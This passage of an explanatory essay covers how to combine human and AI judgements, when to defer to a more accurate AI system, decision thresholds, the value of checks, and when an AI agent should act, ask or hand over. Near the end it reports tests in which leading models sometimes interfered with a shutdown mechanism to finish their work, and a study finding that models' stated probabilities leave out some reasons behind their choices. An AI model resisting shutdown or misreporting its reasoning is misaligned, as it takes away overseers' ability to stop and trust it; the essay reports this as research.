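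*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that represents the same dependence explicitly. The model assumes that each party has a hidden score for every possible answer, and it estimates how strongly the two parties' scores are correlated. It can combine a person's single answer and confidence rating ("low", "medium" or "high") with a machine's probabilities for every option. It takes much more computing than the regression used by Yáñez and colleagues. On one set of questions, they estimated that the Bayesian model would need 12 to 13 days, while their regression took seconds and was slightly more accurate.

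The choice of rule depends mainly on the evidence record.

| Evidence record | Rule to use |
|---|---|
| Complete | Multiply the starting odds by the ratio of each item once |
| Partial, with the shared items known | Multiply the two parties' odds and divide by the odds from what they share |
| Partial, with only a rough idea of the overlap | Add the two parties' evidence in log-odds, weighted for overlap |
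| Absent, with many past cases | Fit a confidence-weighted logistic combination, or the Bayesian model if there are many possible answers and enough computing time |
| Absent, with few past cases | Average the log-odds of parties of similar accuracy, and treat the result as provisional |

Taking the median is another simple way to combine judgements from several AI systems. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the median of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 human forecasters. The test had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a real difference.

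### When a pool can beat its best member

A good pooling rule can only use information that the weaker party adds. Let h be the strength of the person's signal, a the strength of the AI system's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Strength here means how well a party separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to the noise in its judgement. In the model by Steyvers and colleagues, the best possible combination has a squared strength of

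(h² + a² − 2ρha) / (1 − ρ²).

If the AI system is stronger, this equals

a² + (h − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²).

The second term is what the person adds. It is zero when h = ρa, which means that her judgement adds no information to the AI system's. The yes-or-no model by Kong and colleagues leads to the same formula, so the result is easy to convert into accuracy. Suppose the AI system is right 84% of the time and the person 79%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the best combination is right 86% of the time. If the correlation is 0.7, the best combination is still right only about 84% of the time. A person who is right only 66% of the time adds nothing even when the correlation is 0.4.

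Steyvers and colleagues measured these correlations with 145 people and five image-recognition programs that named the objects in distorted photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. They tested whether a mixed pair could beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, which is more than synergy requires. According to their formula, with correlations close to the measured ones, a mixed pair can do this only when the program's strength is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's.

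Each party's confidence can help determine which one to believe. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 64% of the time when the model combined only their answers, and 72% when it also used both parties' confidence. Accuracy reached 75% when the model corrected for each party's tendency to mistake particular objects for others. Yáñez and colleagues later applied a simpler regression to the same photographs and found no benefit from using confidence. The value of confidence therefore depends partly on the rule used to combine the judgements.

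Campagner and colleagues draw on a related theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, which shows that a rule that considers only each party's overall accuracy generally cannot achieve synergy. If the AI system is right 84% of the time and the person 79%, the team has reason to favour the AI system in every disagreement, but then its answers are the same as the AI system's. To do better than the AI system alone, the team needs information that varies from case to case, such as confidence or evidence, or a fact about the cases themselves.

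Suppose the base rate of a disease is 10%, and two independent readers each classify 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones correctly. If the team reports the disease only when both readers do, it is right for 64% of sick patients and 96% of healthy ones, or about 93% of all patients. Either reader alone is right for 80%, so the team has synergy in the formal sense. But calling everyone healthy would be right for 90% of patients, and the team misses 36% of sick patients, while each reader alone misses 20%. A team can therefore have synergy in accuracy and still be worse at the task it cares about, such as finding sick patients.

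All these calculations assume that the team knows how good the AI system is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) examine when a person can be sure that an AI system will improve her estimates if she knows its quality only roughly. If she believes that its estimates follow the truth at least slightly, and that its errors are not positively correlated with hers, she can always improve her estimates by giving its new information a small weight. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is certain only if the AI system is better or her own errors are larger. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models in forecasting and social science. Asking the models to consider what others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not reliably remove them. A team with positively correlated errors can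 still gain on average, but it needs past outcomes to set the weights.

Shared errors also explain why adding people often helps less than expected. If three people are each right 67.8% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 75.6% of the time. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer diagnosis experiment in which people without AI help had this average accuracy, but their majority votes were right only 70.5% of the time.

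### Where pooling helped

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models of the GPT-4 generation, covering 2,133 written cases. A diagnosis received one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy, then added them up for each diagnosis.

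Suppose a physician and a model are weighted equally. The physician lists pneumonia and then heart failure, while the model lists heart failure and then asthma. Heart failure ranks first with 1.5 points, followed by pneumonia with 1 and asthma with 0.5.

Combining one physician with one model produced better lists of diagnoses than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis, so points built up on right diagnoses more than on any single wrong one. The models agreed with each other much more often, including when they were wrong.

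The gain may be smaller in a clinic. Editors had selected the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as a likely upper bound. The models are also old, and a stronger model would leave fewer errors to correct, unless its remaining errors were the ones physicians were best at catching.

Yáñez and colleagues found a similar pattern in neuroscience. They showed 171 experts two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and asked which was real. Three Llama 2 models were more accurate than the experts at the same task, but adding a human judgement still improved every combination of models. When the researchers removed confidence from the calculation, adding a human judgement no longer reliably helped.

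They chose these models deliberately, because a far better model might leave people with nothing to add. They also used the test questions on which the gap between people and models was smaller. The result therefore shows that weaker human judges can improve a pool when the gap is moderate, but not that they would improve one built on the best current models.

Combining independent votes can improve accuracy even when the voters don't give probabilities. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule in which a person and an AI system answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. Across 10 existing datasets, the rule was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI system's advice. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from the extra human judgement.

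This rule is in effect a majority vote among two people and an AI system, so it fails when people are poor judges. Suppose the AI system is right 77% of the time and all errors are independent. If people are right 70% of the time, the vote is right 81% of the time. If they are right 51% of the time, the vote is right only 64% of the time, well below the AI system's 77%. In the simulations, the only tests in which the rule did worse than advice with explanations were some of those on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time.

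### Where the best model beat the pool

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects were still collecting money, so nobody could know the answer. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. The researchers combined the managers' judgements into one ranking.

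| Forecaster | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best three models combined | about 0.69 |
| Best investor and best model combined | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 |

No combination of a person and a model beat the better of the two, and no larger pool beat Gemini. Of all the pairs, only Gemini with GPT-5 Mini did better than its better member, reaching 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

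The gap in accuracy was large, and the pool gave both members equal weight. The published figures also imply a correlation of roughly 0.58 between the best investor's ranking and Gemini's. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, so by the formula above, the investor's would add nothing if its correlation with the outcome were 0.58 × 0.74, or 0.43. It was 0.45, so even ideal weights would have gained almost nothing, because Gemini had also got right most of what the investor got right.

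Everyone had also read the same standardised summaries, so no person had private evidence to contribute. The physicians and models in the diagnosis study also worked from the same information, but they were closer in accuracy and made different mistakes. On the production line, the engineer has inspected the machine and the AI system has not, so the engineer, unlike the investors and physicians, can contribute private evidence.

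The researchers also could not identify Gemini as the best forecaster until the projects closed, and with 30 projects they could not distinguish the leading models statistically. In a second set of 26 projects, the models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.54 with their rankings in the first set. A team that chose the top model from the first set might therefore have chosen the wrong one for the second. Until one forecaster has a long enough record to establish a clear lead, pooling several strong forecasters is a reasonable way to avoid relying on the wrong one.

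## How far to defer to the more accurate party

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions about machine faults correctly 90% of the time and an engineer 70% of the time, and they disagree about a machine. The off-switch game dealt with an AI system's reasons to defer to a person. Here the engineer has to decide whether to defer to the AI system, and whether the opinion of the less accurate party should count at all.

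### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief on a question should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them, a view called preemption. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main case for preemption, the track-record argument, also found in Joseph Raz's work. On this argument, if an authority reliably outperforms someone, any compromise between the two views risks being less accurate than the authority's view alone.

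The argument holds in the engineer's case. If the two parties' errors are independent, only the AI system is right on 27% of all questions, and only the engineer is right on 7%. Siding with the AI system in every disagreement keeps accuracy at 90%, while siding with the engineer in a random half of them lowers it to 80%.

An AI system can count as an authority even if it has no beliefs. Lange draws here on Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) and on Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority as someone who is much better placed than a particular person, on a particular subject and at a particular time, and who can help that person reach the truth. The same system may therefore be an authority for a family doctor but not for a specialist.

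The rival view, total evidence, holds that the authority's judgement is a strong reason, which a person should weigh together with their other reasons. Lange defends a version of this view and argues that AI makes three old objections to preemption more serious. First, an authority may have missed something the layperson knows, and a system's good record encourages users to assume that it has missed nothing. Second, people can get stuck with a bad authority, and an AI system may show none of the hesitation or incoherence that would reveal a bad human expert. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons.

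The first objection is the strongest. A system that states calibrated probabilities shows something like hesitation, which partly answers the second objection. The third is about understanding, but a patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that is better understood.

### A missing fact and a hunch

Before the engineer and the AI system on the production line compared records, the AI system put the probability of a fault at 47%. The engineer had seen metal flakes in the grease, which favour a fault with a likelihood ratio of 3. However good its record is, the AI system hadn't taken the flakes into account, and including them raises the probability to 73%. Strict preemption would leave it at 47%, which is wrong. A defender of preemption can reply that an authority's judgement replaces only the reasons the authority has already weighed. With that restriction, preemption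 also allows 73%.

Now suppose the AI system knows about everything the engineer has seen, and the engineer has only a feeling that the machine is faulty. Past notes show that the engineer gets this feeling with 55% of faulty machines and 50% of sound ones. The feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it would raise the probability of a fault from 47% to 49%. The total evidence view allows that adjustment and the preemption view does not, but few decisions would depend on such a small change.

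A hunch may also come from a fact that nobody has put into words, such as a change in the machine's pitch, so it is worth asking the engineer what prompted it. If the engineer heard or saw something, that observation belongs in the evidence record, where the AI system can weigh it too.

The two views differ more about how confident to be than about which answer to give. In both rows below, the AI system is right 90% of the time and the engineer 70%.

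| Engineer's errors | Disagrees when the AI system is right | Disagrees when it is wrong | Chance the AI system is right after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the AI system's | 30% | 70% | 79% |
| Include three-quarters of the AI system's errors | 25% | 25% | 90% |

In both rows, the AI system's answer is more likely to be right than the engineer's. In the first row, though, a disagreement raises the chance that the AI system is wrong from 10% to 21%, and someone who follows preemption ignores this information. In the second row, a disagreement is not a warning sign, because the engineer disagrees just as often when the AI system is right as when it is wrong.

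A team can tell which row it is in only from a record of its past disagreements. Until it has that record, the engineer can adopt the AI system's answer and still write down that they disagreed.

### Forecasting

These questions matter in practice because skilled people may no longer clearly outperform AI systems at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) tested whether each leading AI system was as accurate as superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that there is none.

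Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before. These questions often concern one-off events and take more judgement than extending a data series.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with systems answering newer questions, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and updated little, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems may be repackaging market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with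 the prices it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 entries with the market prices they had received. By 11 August 2026, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. So on these questions, neither the best AI system nor the superforecasters had clearly improved on copying the price.

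Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professionals answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots has done against the professionals, where a score of 0 would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
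| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far from significant (p = 0.935). Those figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 6 points either way, so a real lead for either side is possible, though probably not one as large as the professionals had in early 2025. Individual rankings favour people more, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie holds only for the best bots.

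Both comparisons mostly leave out conditional questions. De Neufville points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the probability of an outcome is of limited use to someone making a decision, who also needs to know what would make it more or less likely. The engineer wants to know the chance of a breakdown if the line keeps running and the chance if it slows down. Only one of these conditions will occur, so a tournament can't score both forecasts. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and expects AI to be good at conditional questions, but the parity results don't show that it is.

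A superforecaster has no track-record reason to defer to an AI system that is equally accurate, and pooling the two forecasts makes more sense. Most people forecast much less accurately than superforecasters, so such a system is probably well ahead of them, and they have a strong reason to defer to it.

### Diagnosis

The lead is much larger in one recent medical study, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Better Than Doctors* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the results. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet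 searches, and 22% without. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

With a gap that large, a generalist's unsupported opinion should count for little. If the errors were independent, the system would be right and a physician with references wrong on about 53% of the hard cases, and the reverse would be true on 6%. When only one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten.

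The comparison included no specialists, though. Sizov's Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors in Difficult Cases* (2026) notes that the physicians worked individually and that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The result therefore supports generalists treating the system as an authority on such cases, but doesn't show whether specialists should.

The simulation also had no real patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish patient outcomes, and Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital. Both parties got their information from the same simulated cases, so the physicians could not contribute anything they had noticed at the bedside, such as how a patient looked while answering. The simulation therefore shows the value of a physician's different reading of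 the same facts, but not the value of an extra fact.

### What a track record licenses

A good record on one kind of question justifies deference only on that kind of question. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2026 study of 21 language models on 29 standard clinical cases. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before settling on one. A doctor could reasonably rely on such a model for the final diagnosis but would have no grounds for letting it decide which possibilities to rule out first.

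The record also applies only to the version of the whole system that was tested, including its instructions and search tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that specialised forecasting software built around a model improves forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Someone who reads about a winning forecasting system and then asks the model without that software is consulting a weaker forecaster. In Microsoft's study, by contrast, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to Sizov.

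The smaller the gap in accuracy between two parties, the more cases a team needs to tell which is more accurate. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The team would need about 60 shared questions to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 200 if the accuracies were 80% and 90%, and about 900 if they were 80% and 85%. When the parties are that close, the team would usually do better to pool their judgements than to spend years finding out which to follow.

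A forecaster's record can look better than it is because of who is included in the comparison. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd against 1,130 people in Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. Among the people who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, it ranked 33rd of 54. Both rankings are correct, but someone deciding whether to defer to the bot should look at how it ranked against people like themselves.

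Choosing the winner from a large field has a similar effect. If 500 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market, about 25 would still look significantly better at the usual 5% level. Before deferring to the top system, a team should therefore test it again on new questions whose answers it cannot have read. This rules out many questions that have already been resolved.

### A rule for overriding

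Lange proposes that users defer by default and hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the system's tested domain;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This total evidence view is surprisingly close to preemption. If none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, and a bare hunch gets no weight. That seems right for choosing an answer, provided the dissent is recorded. The view's weakness is the last condition, because almost anyone can persuade themselves that the system overlooked something. In the knee-scan study, the system was right in more than half of the cases where the radiologists overruled it.

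A team can make the condition harder to abuse with a written procedure:

1. Before overriding, the person names the evidence the AI system lacked. "It didn't see the flakes in the grease" is enough, and "I've got a bad feeling about this one" is not. The person can also name one of Lange's other three conditions.
2. The person gives the AI system that evidence, without revealing the answer they favour, and asks for a new probability.
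3. If they still disagree, the team records both answers, the evidence and the final choice before anyone knows the outcome.
4. The team scores overrides separately from all other cases.

The second step will settle many cases. De Neufville mentions that AI forecasting agents can't open some web pages that people can read, and a person can fix that by pasting in the text. If the AI system hardly changes its estimate after getting the new evidence, the person can no longer say that it lacked that information. They would have to show that it misread the evidence, for example by mistaking flakes of bearing steel for dirt.

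Overrides need separate scoring because they are rare, and a good overall average can hide a poor record on them. When the person and the AI system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so overriding improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the time. Suppose that in one year the engineer overrides the AI system 20 times, citing specific evidence, and is right 13 times. On another 20 occasions the engineer has only a hunch, so follows the AI system and notes the dissent. The hunch would have been right 5 times.

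Overriding on named evidence gained a net six correct answers (13 right, 7 wrong), while acting on the hunches would have lost a net ten. With only 20 cases each, the 95% intervals for accuracy are wide (43–82% for the overrides and 11–47% for the hunches). These results are enough to justify no longer acting on hunches, but not yet enough to be sure that the overrides help. Recording the hunches takes almost no effort and gives the engineer a fair chance to show that they deserve more weight.

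### What general deference costs

The track-record argument applies to one question at a time, but a person who defers on every question for years may lose the ability to notice when they shouldn't. Lange calls this expertise atrophy, and Marchal and colleagues list "cognitive deskilling" among the risks of relying on AI agents for knowledge. Lange replies that conditional deference protects skill, because experts have to stay alert for cases where they shouldn't defer.

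That reply is too optimistic. If the AI system is nearly always right, those situations are rare, and watching for rare events is poor practice at diagnosing patients or inspecting machines. People can instead practise by recording a private judgement on, say, one case in ten and comparing it with the outcome, while still acting on the AI system's answer. This takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and it shows whether their skill is slipping.

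Some skills may not be worth keeping. Few engineers need to do long division by hand, and a hospital might decide that its doctors no longer need to read a certain kind of scan unaided. Skills are worth protecting if they give people evidence the AI system lacks, such as examining a patient, or help them notice when a case is beyond the system's abilities, such as recognising an unfamiliar fault. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, though nobody yet knows how much practice this requires.

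The other drawback appears only when many people defer to the same few models. Suppose 100 hospitals use a model that has a 10% chance of missing a new disease, while each hospital's own doctors have a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the other hospitals. If all the hospitals follow the model, they will make fewer mistakes on average, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 miss the disease and none can warn the others. If they rely on their own doctors instead, about 30 will miss it, but about 70 will find it and can warn the rest.

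Doctors who trained on the same textbooks also share mistakes, so doctors and AI models differ less in this respect than they appear to. Using models from several developers helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make many of the same errors.

Widespread deference can also reduce the independent judgement that made the authority good. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its written rationale for one forecast cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. If traders start following such systems while the systems follow the traders' prices, each will seem to confirm the other, but their agreement will add very little new information.

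Hospitals, forecasting platforms and other institutions have a reason to pay some people to judge without seeing the AI system's answer, and to keep those judgements on file as a way of finding errors later. This doesn't give an individual doctor or forecaster a reason to act on a worse answer today, because they can defer to the system when acting and still report an independent opinion.

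## From a joint probability to a decision

After counting each piece of evidence only once, the engineer and the AI system on the production line put the probability of a fault at 73%. To decide whether to stop the line, they also need to know how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Who supplies the probability and who supplies the costs

The probability depends on evidence, so the engineer and the AI system estimate it together. Whoever is responsible for the consequences, here the plant manager, should judge how bad each outcome would be. The AI system can look up some of the relevant facts, such as the price of a new bearing, but people have to decide how to weigh lost output against a risk to workers.

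A recommendation on its own combines a probability with a judgment of how bad each mistake would be, so it can hide a disagreement about either. Suppose two doctors both recommend treatment. One puts the probability of disease at 30% and thinks a missed case is three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The other puts it at 60% and thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. Each doctor's figures justify treatment, even though the figures differ. Doctors can also argue at length about the evidence when they disagree only about how bad each mistake would be, which no test result will settle.

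The costs an AI system is using are just as hard to identify. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models medical cases and asked each for a probability of disease and, separately, for a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer. They calculated which costs best explained the decisions. The costs that the models described when asked matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions. The calculated costs matched 61% to 82%, though the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its choices in the right direction, but the choices of GPT-5 with high reasoning still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.

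Newer models follow such instructions more closely. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They worded the same instruction in three ways: act if the probability is above 33%, treat a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed threshold under all three. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was a bet.

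A team can avoid most of this problem by using only the AI system's probability and doing the rest of the arithmetic itself. It should still ask for the system's recommendation as a check. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that models' stated probabilities often leave out some of the information behind their choices, although the omissions are small for the strongest models. If the recommendation doesn't fit the probability and the costs, the team should ask what else the system took into account.

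### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. Let p be the probability of a fault, F the extra loss from a false alarm and M the extra loss from a miss, each compared with making the right choice.

Stopping is a mistake only if the machine is sound, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Running on is a mistake only if the machine is faulty, so its expected loss is p × M. Stopping is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

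p > F / (F + M).

A needless stop would cost 300,000, and running on with a fault would cost 200,000. The threshold is therefore 300,000 / 500,000, or 60%.

| Whose probability | Probability of a fault | Expected loss from stopping | Expected loss from running on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 57% | 129,000 | 114,000 | Run |
| AI system alone | 47% | 159,000 | 94,000 | Run |
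| Average of the two | 52% | 144,000 | 104,000 | Run |
| Each item of evidence once | 73% | 82,000 | 145,000 | Stop |

Each party alone would have kept the line running, so a vote would have been unanimous for that choice. Given the full evidence, stopping is the better decision, because keeping the line running would cost an extra 64,000 on average.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975. To use it, someone must put a figure on every cost, which is often the hardest part. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, instead start from the probability and work out how large the ratio of M to F must be to justify acting. The minimum ratio is (1 − p)/p. At 73% it is 0.375, so the manager should stop the line if a missed fault would cost more than 112,500. The manager may be confident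 that it would without knowing whether the true figure is 150,000 or 250,000.

Nixon and colleagues give the medical example of a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They compare these two errors separately in terms of her health, public health and money, and conclude that the doctor should wait and watch. Separate comparisons avoid putting a price on illness, but when they favor different choices, somebody still has to decide which matters most.

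The threshold can also vary from case to case. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that it depends on how ill the patient is and on how the doctor and patient weigh the harms. Evidence can change the costs as well as the probability. If metal flakes in the grease mean a fault is far advanced, running on might cost more than 200,000, so the manager should lower the threshold.

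### Whether to check first

The value of information is how much a further check is expected to reduce the loss from the decision. Suppose the team can buy a perfect check of the machine for 50,000. At a probability of 73%, the best choice without the check is to stop, with an expected loss of about 82,000. The check would remove that loss, so buying it would save about 32,000 on average after subtracting its price.

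If the team had counted the vibration reading twice, it would have put the probability at 91%. The expected loss from stopping would then have looked like only 26,000, and the check would have seemed a waste of money. Double counting can therefore lead the team to skip the check that would expose the error before the line stops. The mistake is easy to overlook because the team stops the line at both 73% and 91%.

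The perfect check is worth paying 50,000 for whenever the probability is between 25% and 83%. Below 25% the team should continue without checking, and above 83% it should stop without checking. Ecologists use the same reasoning to decide when to stop monitoring and act, according to *Using social values in the prioritization of research*.

Most checks are imperfect, and their value depends on what the team would do after each result. The hand-held meter in the evidence record can show only whether the vibration sensor is stuck. Given all the other evidence, there is a 62% chance that the meter would show the sensor works, raising the probability of a fault to 93%, and a 38% chance that it would show the sensor is stuck, lowering that probability to 40%. The team would stop in the first case and keep running in the second. Using the meter reduces the expected loss from 82,000 to 44,000, so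 the test is worth up to 38,000.

The two checks work best in sequence. If the team uses the meter first and pays for the perfect check only when the sensor turns out to be stuck, the average loss is about 33,000 plus the cost of the meter test. Going straight to the perfect check costs 50,000.

A check that can't change the decision isn't worth running. If a test could only move the probability from 73% to 68% or 76%, the team would stop the line either way.

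### When nobody trusts a single probability

**Using a range.** Suppose the engineer and the AI system cannot agree on whether the flakes have a likelihood ratio of 1 or 3. The probability of a fault is then between 47% and 73%. The threshold falls inside this range, so the range does not settle the decision. A range of 65% to 80% would, because all of it lies above the threshold. Ranges tend to give no answer in close cases, where people most need one. Choosing the ends of a range also takes as much judgement as choosing a single number.

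**The team can choose an option that does tolerably well under every plausible model.** Stopping has an expected loss of 159,000 at 47%, and running on has an expected loss of 145,000 at 73%. The perfect check costs 50,000 whichever figure is right, which is less than the expected loss of either alternative across the whole range, so the team can buy it without settling the argument about the flakes.

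Byun and Wilder apply this idea to a person who is unsure how good an AI system is. The gain they can guarantee her is proportional to the square of a margin, which shrinks as the AI system's errors become more like hers. Each extra possibility she allows for, however far-fetched, can reduce the guarantee but never increase it, so someone who insists on being safe against everything may end up ignoring a useful system.

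Yes-or-no decisions need extra care because a forecast can raise the expected score while lowering the chance of success. Suppose a project must score at least 50 to be worth funding. Before seeing the AI system's forecast, a funder expects a score of 40 with a standard deviation of 20, which gives a 31% chance of reaching 50 under a normal distribution. The forecast raises the expected score to 43 but reduces the standard deviation to 10, so the chance falls to 24%. Byun and Wilder's rule for such decisions therefore uses cautious bounds on both the probability of success and the expected score.

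**The team could take a step it can undo**, such as running the line at half speed until it knows more. This limits the damage from either mistake, but it also reduces output every hour, and a temporary measure can easily become permanent. The team should write down when it will decide again and what result would make it stop the line or return it to full speed.

**Wait.** Waiting is worthwhile if useful information will arrive before much harm is done. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* considers the time a chemical safety test takes as well as its price, since people may remain exposed in the meantime. On the production line, waiting means keeping the line running. Suppose the 200,000 of damage would build up evenly over the three days before the service on 6 March. If a free and certain answer takes one day, waiting for it has an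 expected loss of about 48,000, well below the 82,000 from stopping now. If the answer takes two days, the expected loss rises to about 97,000, so stopping now is better. Waiting favours whatever is already happening, though people can easily mistake it for a neutral choice.

### When an AI system should act, ask or hand over

An AI system that can act on its own faces a similar calculation. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs a person's time against the harm from an error. If an error is ten times as bad as using a reviewer's time, and the reviewer is always right, the system should ask for a review whenever its own chance of being right is below 90%.

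Reviewers make mistakes too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one, and includes the senior's reliability. Leaving aside the cost of finishing the work, the junior should ask when its chance of being right is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ the cost of asking and L the cost of an error. With the same costs as before, a senior that is right 95% of the time is worth asking below 85%, and one that is right 70% of the time only below 60%.

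In both formulas, asking a person means handing over the whole question. Often the AI system needs only one missing fact, and a less accurate person may be the only one who has it. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists possible questions, estimates the likely answers, and calculates how much each answer would improve its decision. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts. An AI system that is 70% sure might therefore guess the animal in a guessing game but ask another question before making a diagnosis.

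In tests on games, diagnosis, flights and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But it looks only one question ahead, so in the earlier example of the two switches and the light, it would assign no value to asking about either switch.

When many agents ask questions, a person may also not have time to answer them all. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for a missing requirement or add a question to a person's queue. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits, but asking early adds to the queue. Letting agents withdraw a question after they find the answer themselves also changes how much of the person's time they need.

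A probability threshold shouldn't be the only safeguard, because the probability may be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents also ask for approval before taking any irreversible action or exceeding a spending limit.

| The AI system should | When | On the production line |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The step is easy to undo, a person has approved steps of this kind, and no question or check is worth its cost | Take another vibration reading |
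| Ask | Someone may have a fact that could change the decision, and the answer is worth the interruption | Ask what the inspection found |
| Hand over | The step is hard to undo, nobody has set the costs, or the system has no track record on such cases | Leave the decision to stop the line to the manager |

As Benavoli and colleagues propose, an instruction to shut the AI system down should take absolute priority over its task, so that no expected gain can outweigh the instruction. They cite tests in which several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work.

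### Who answers for the decision

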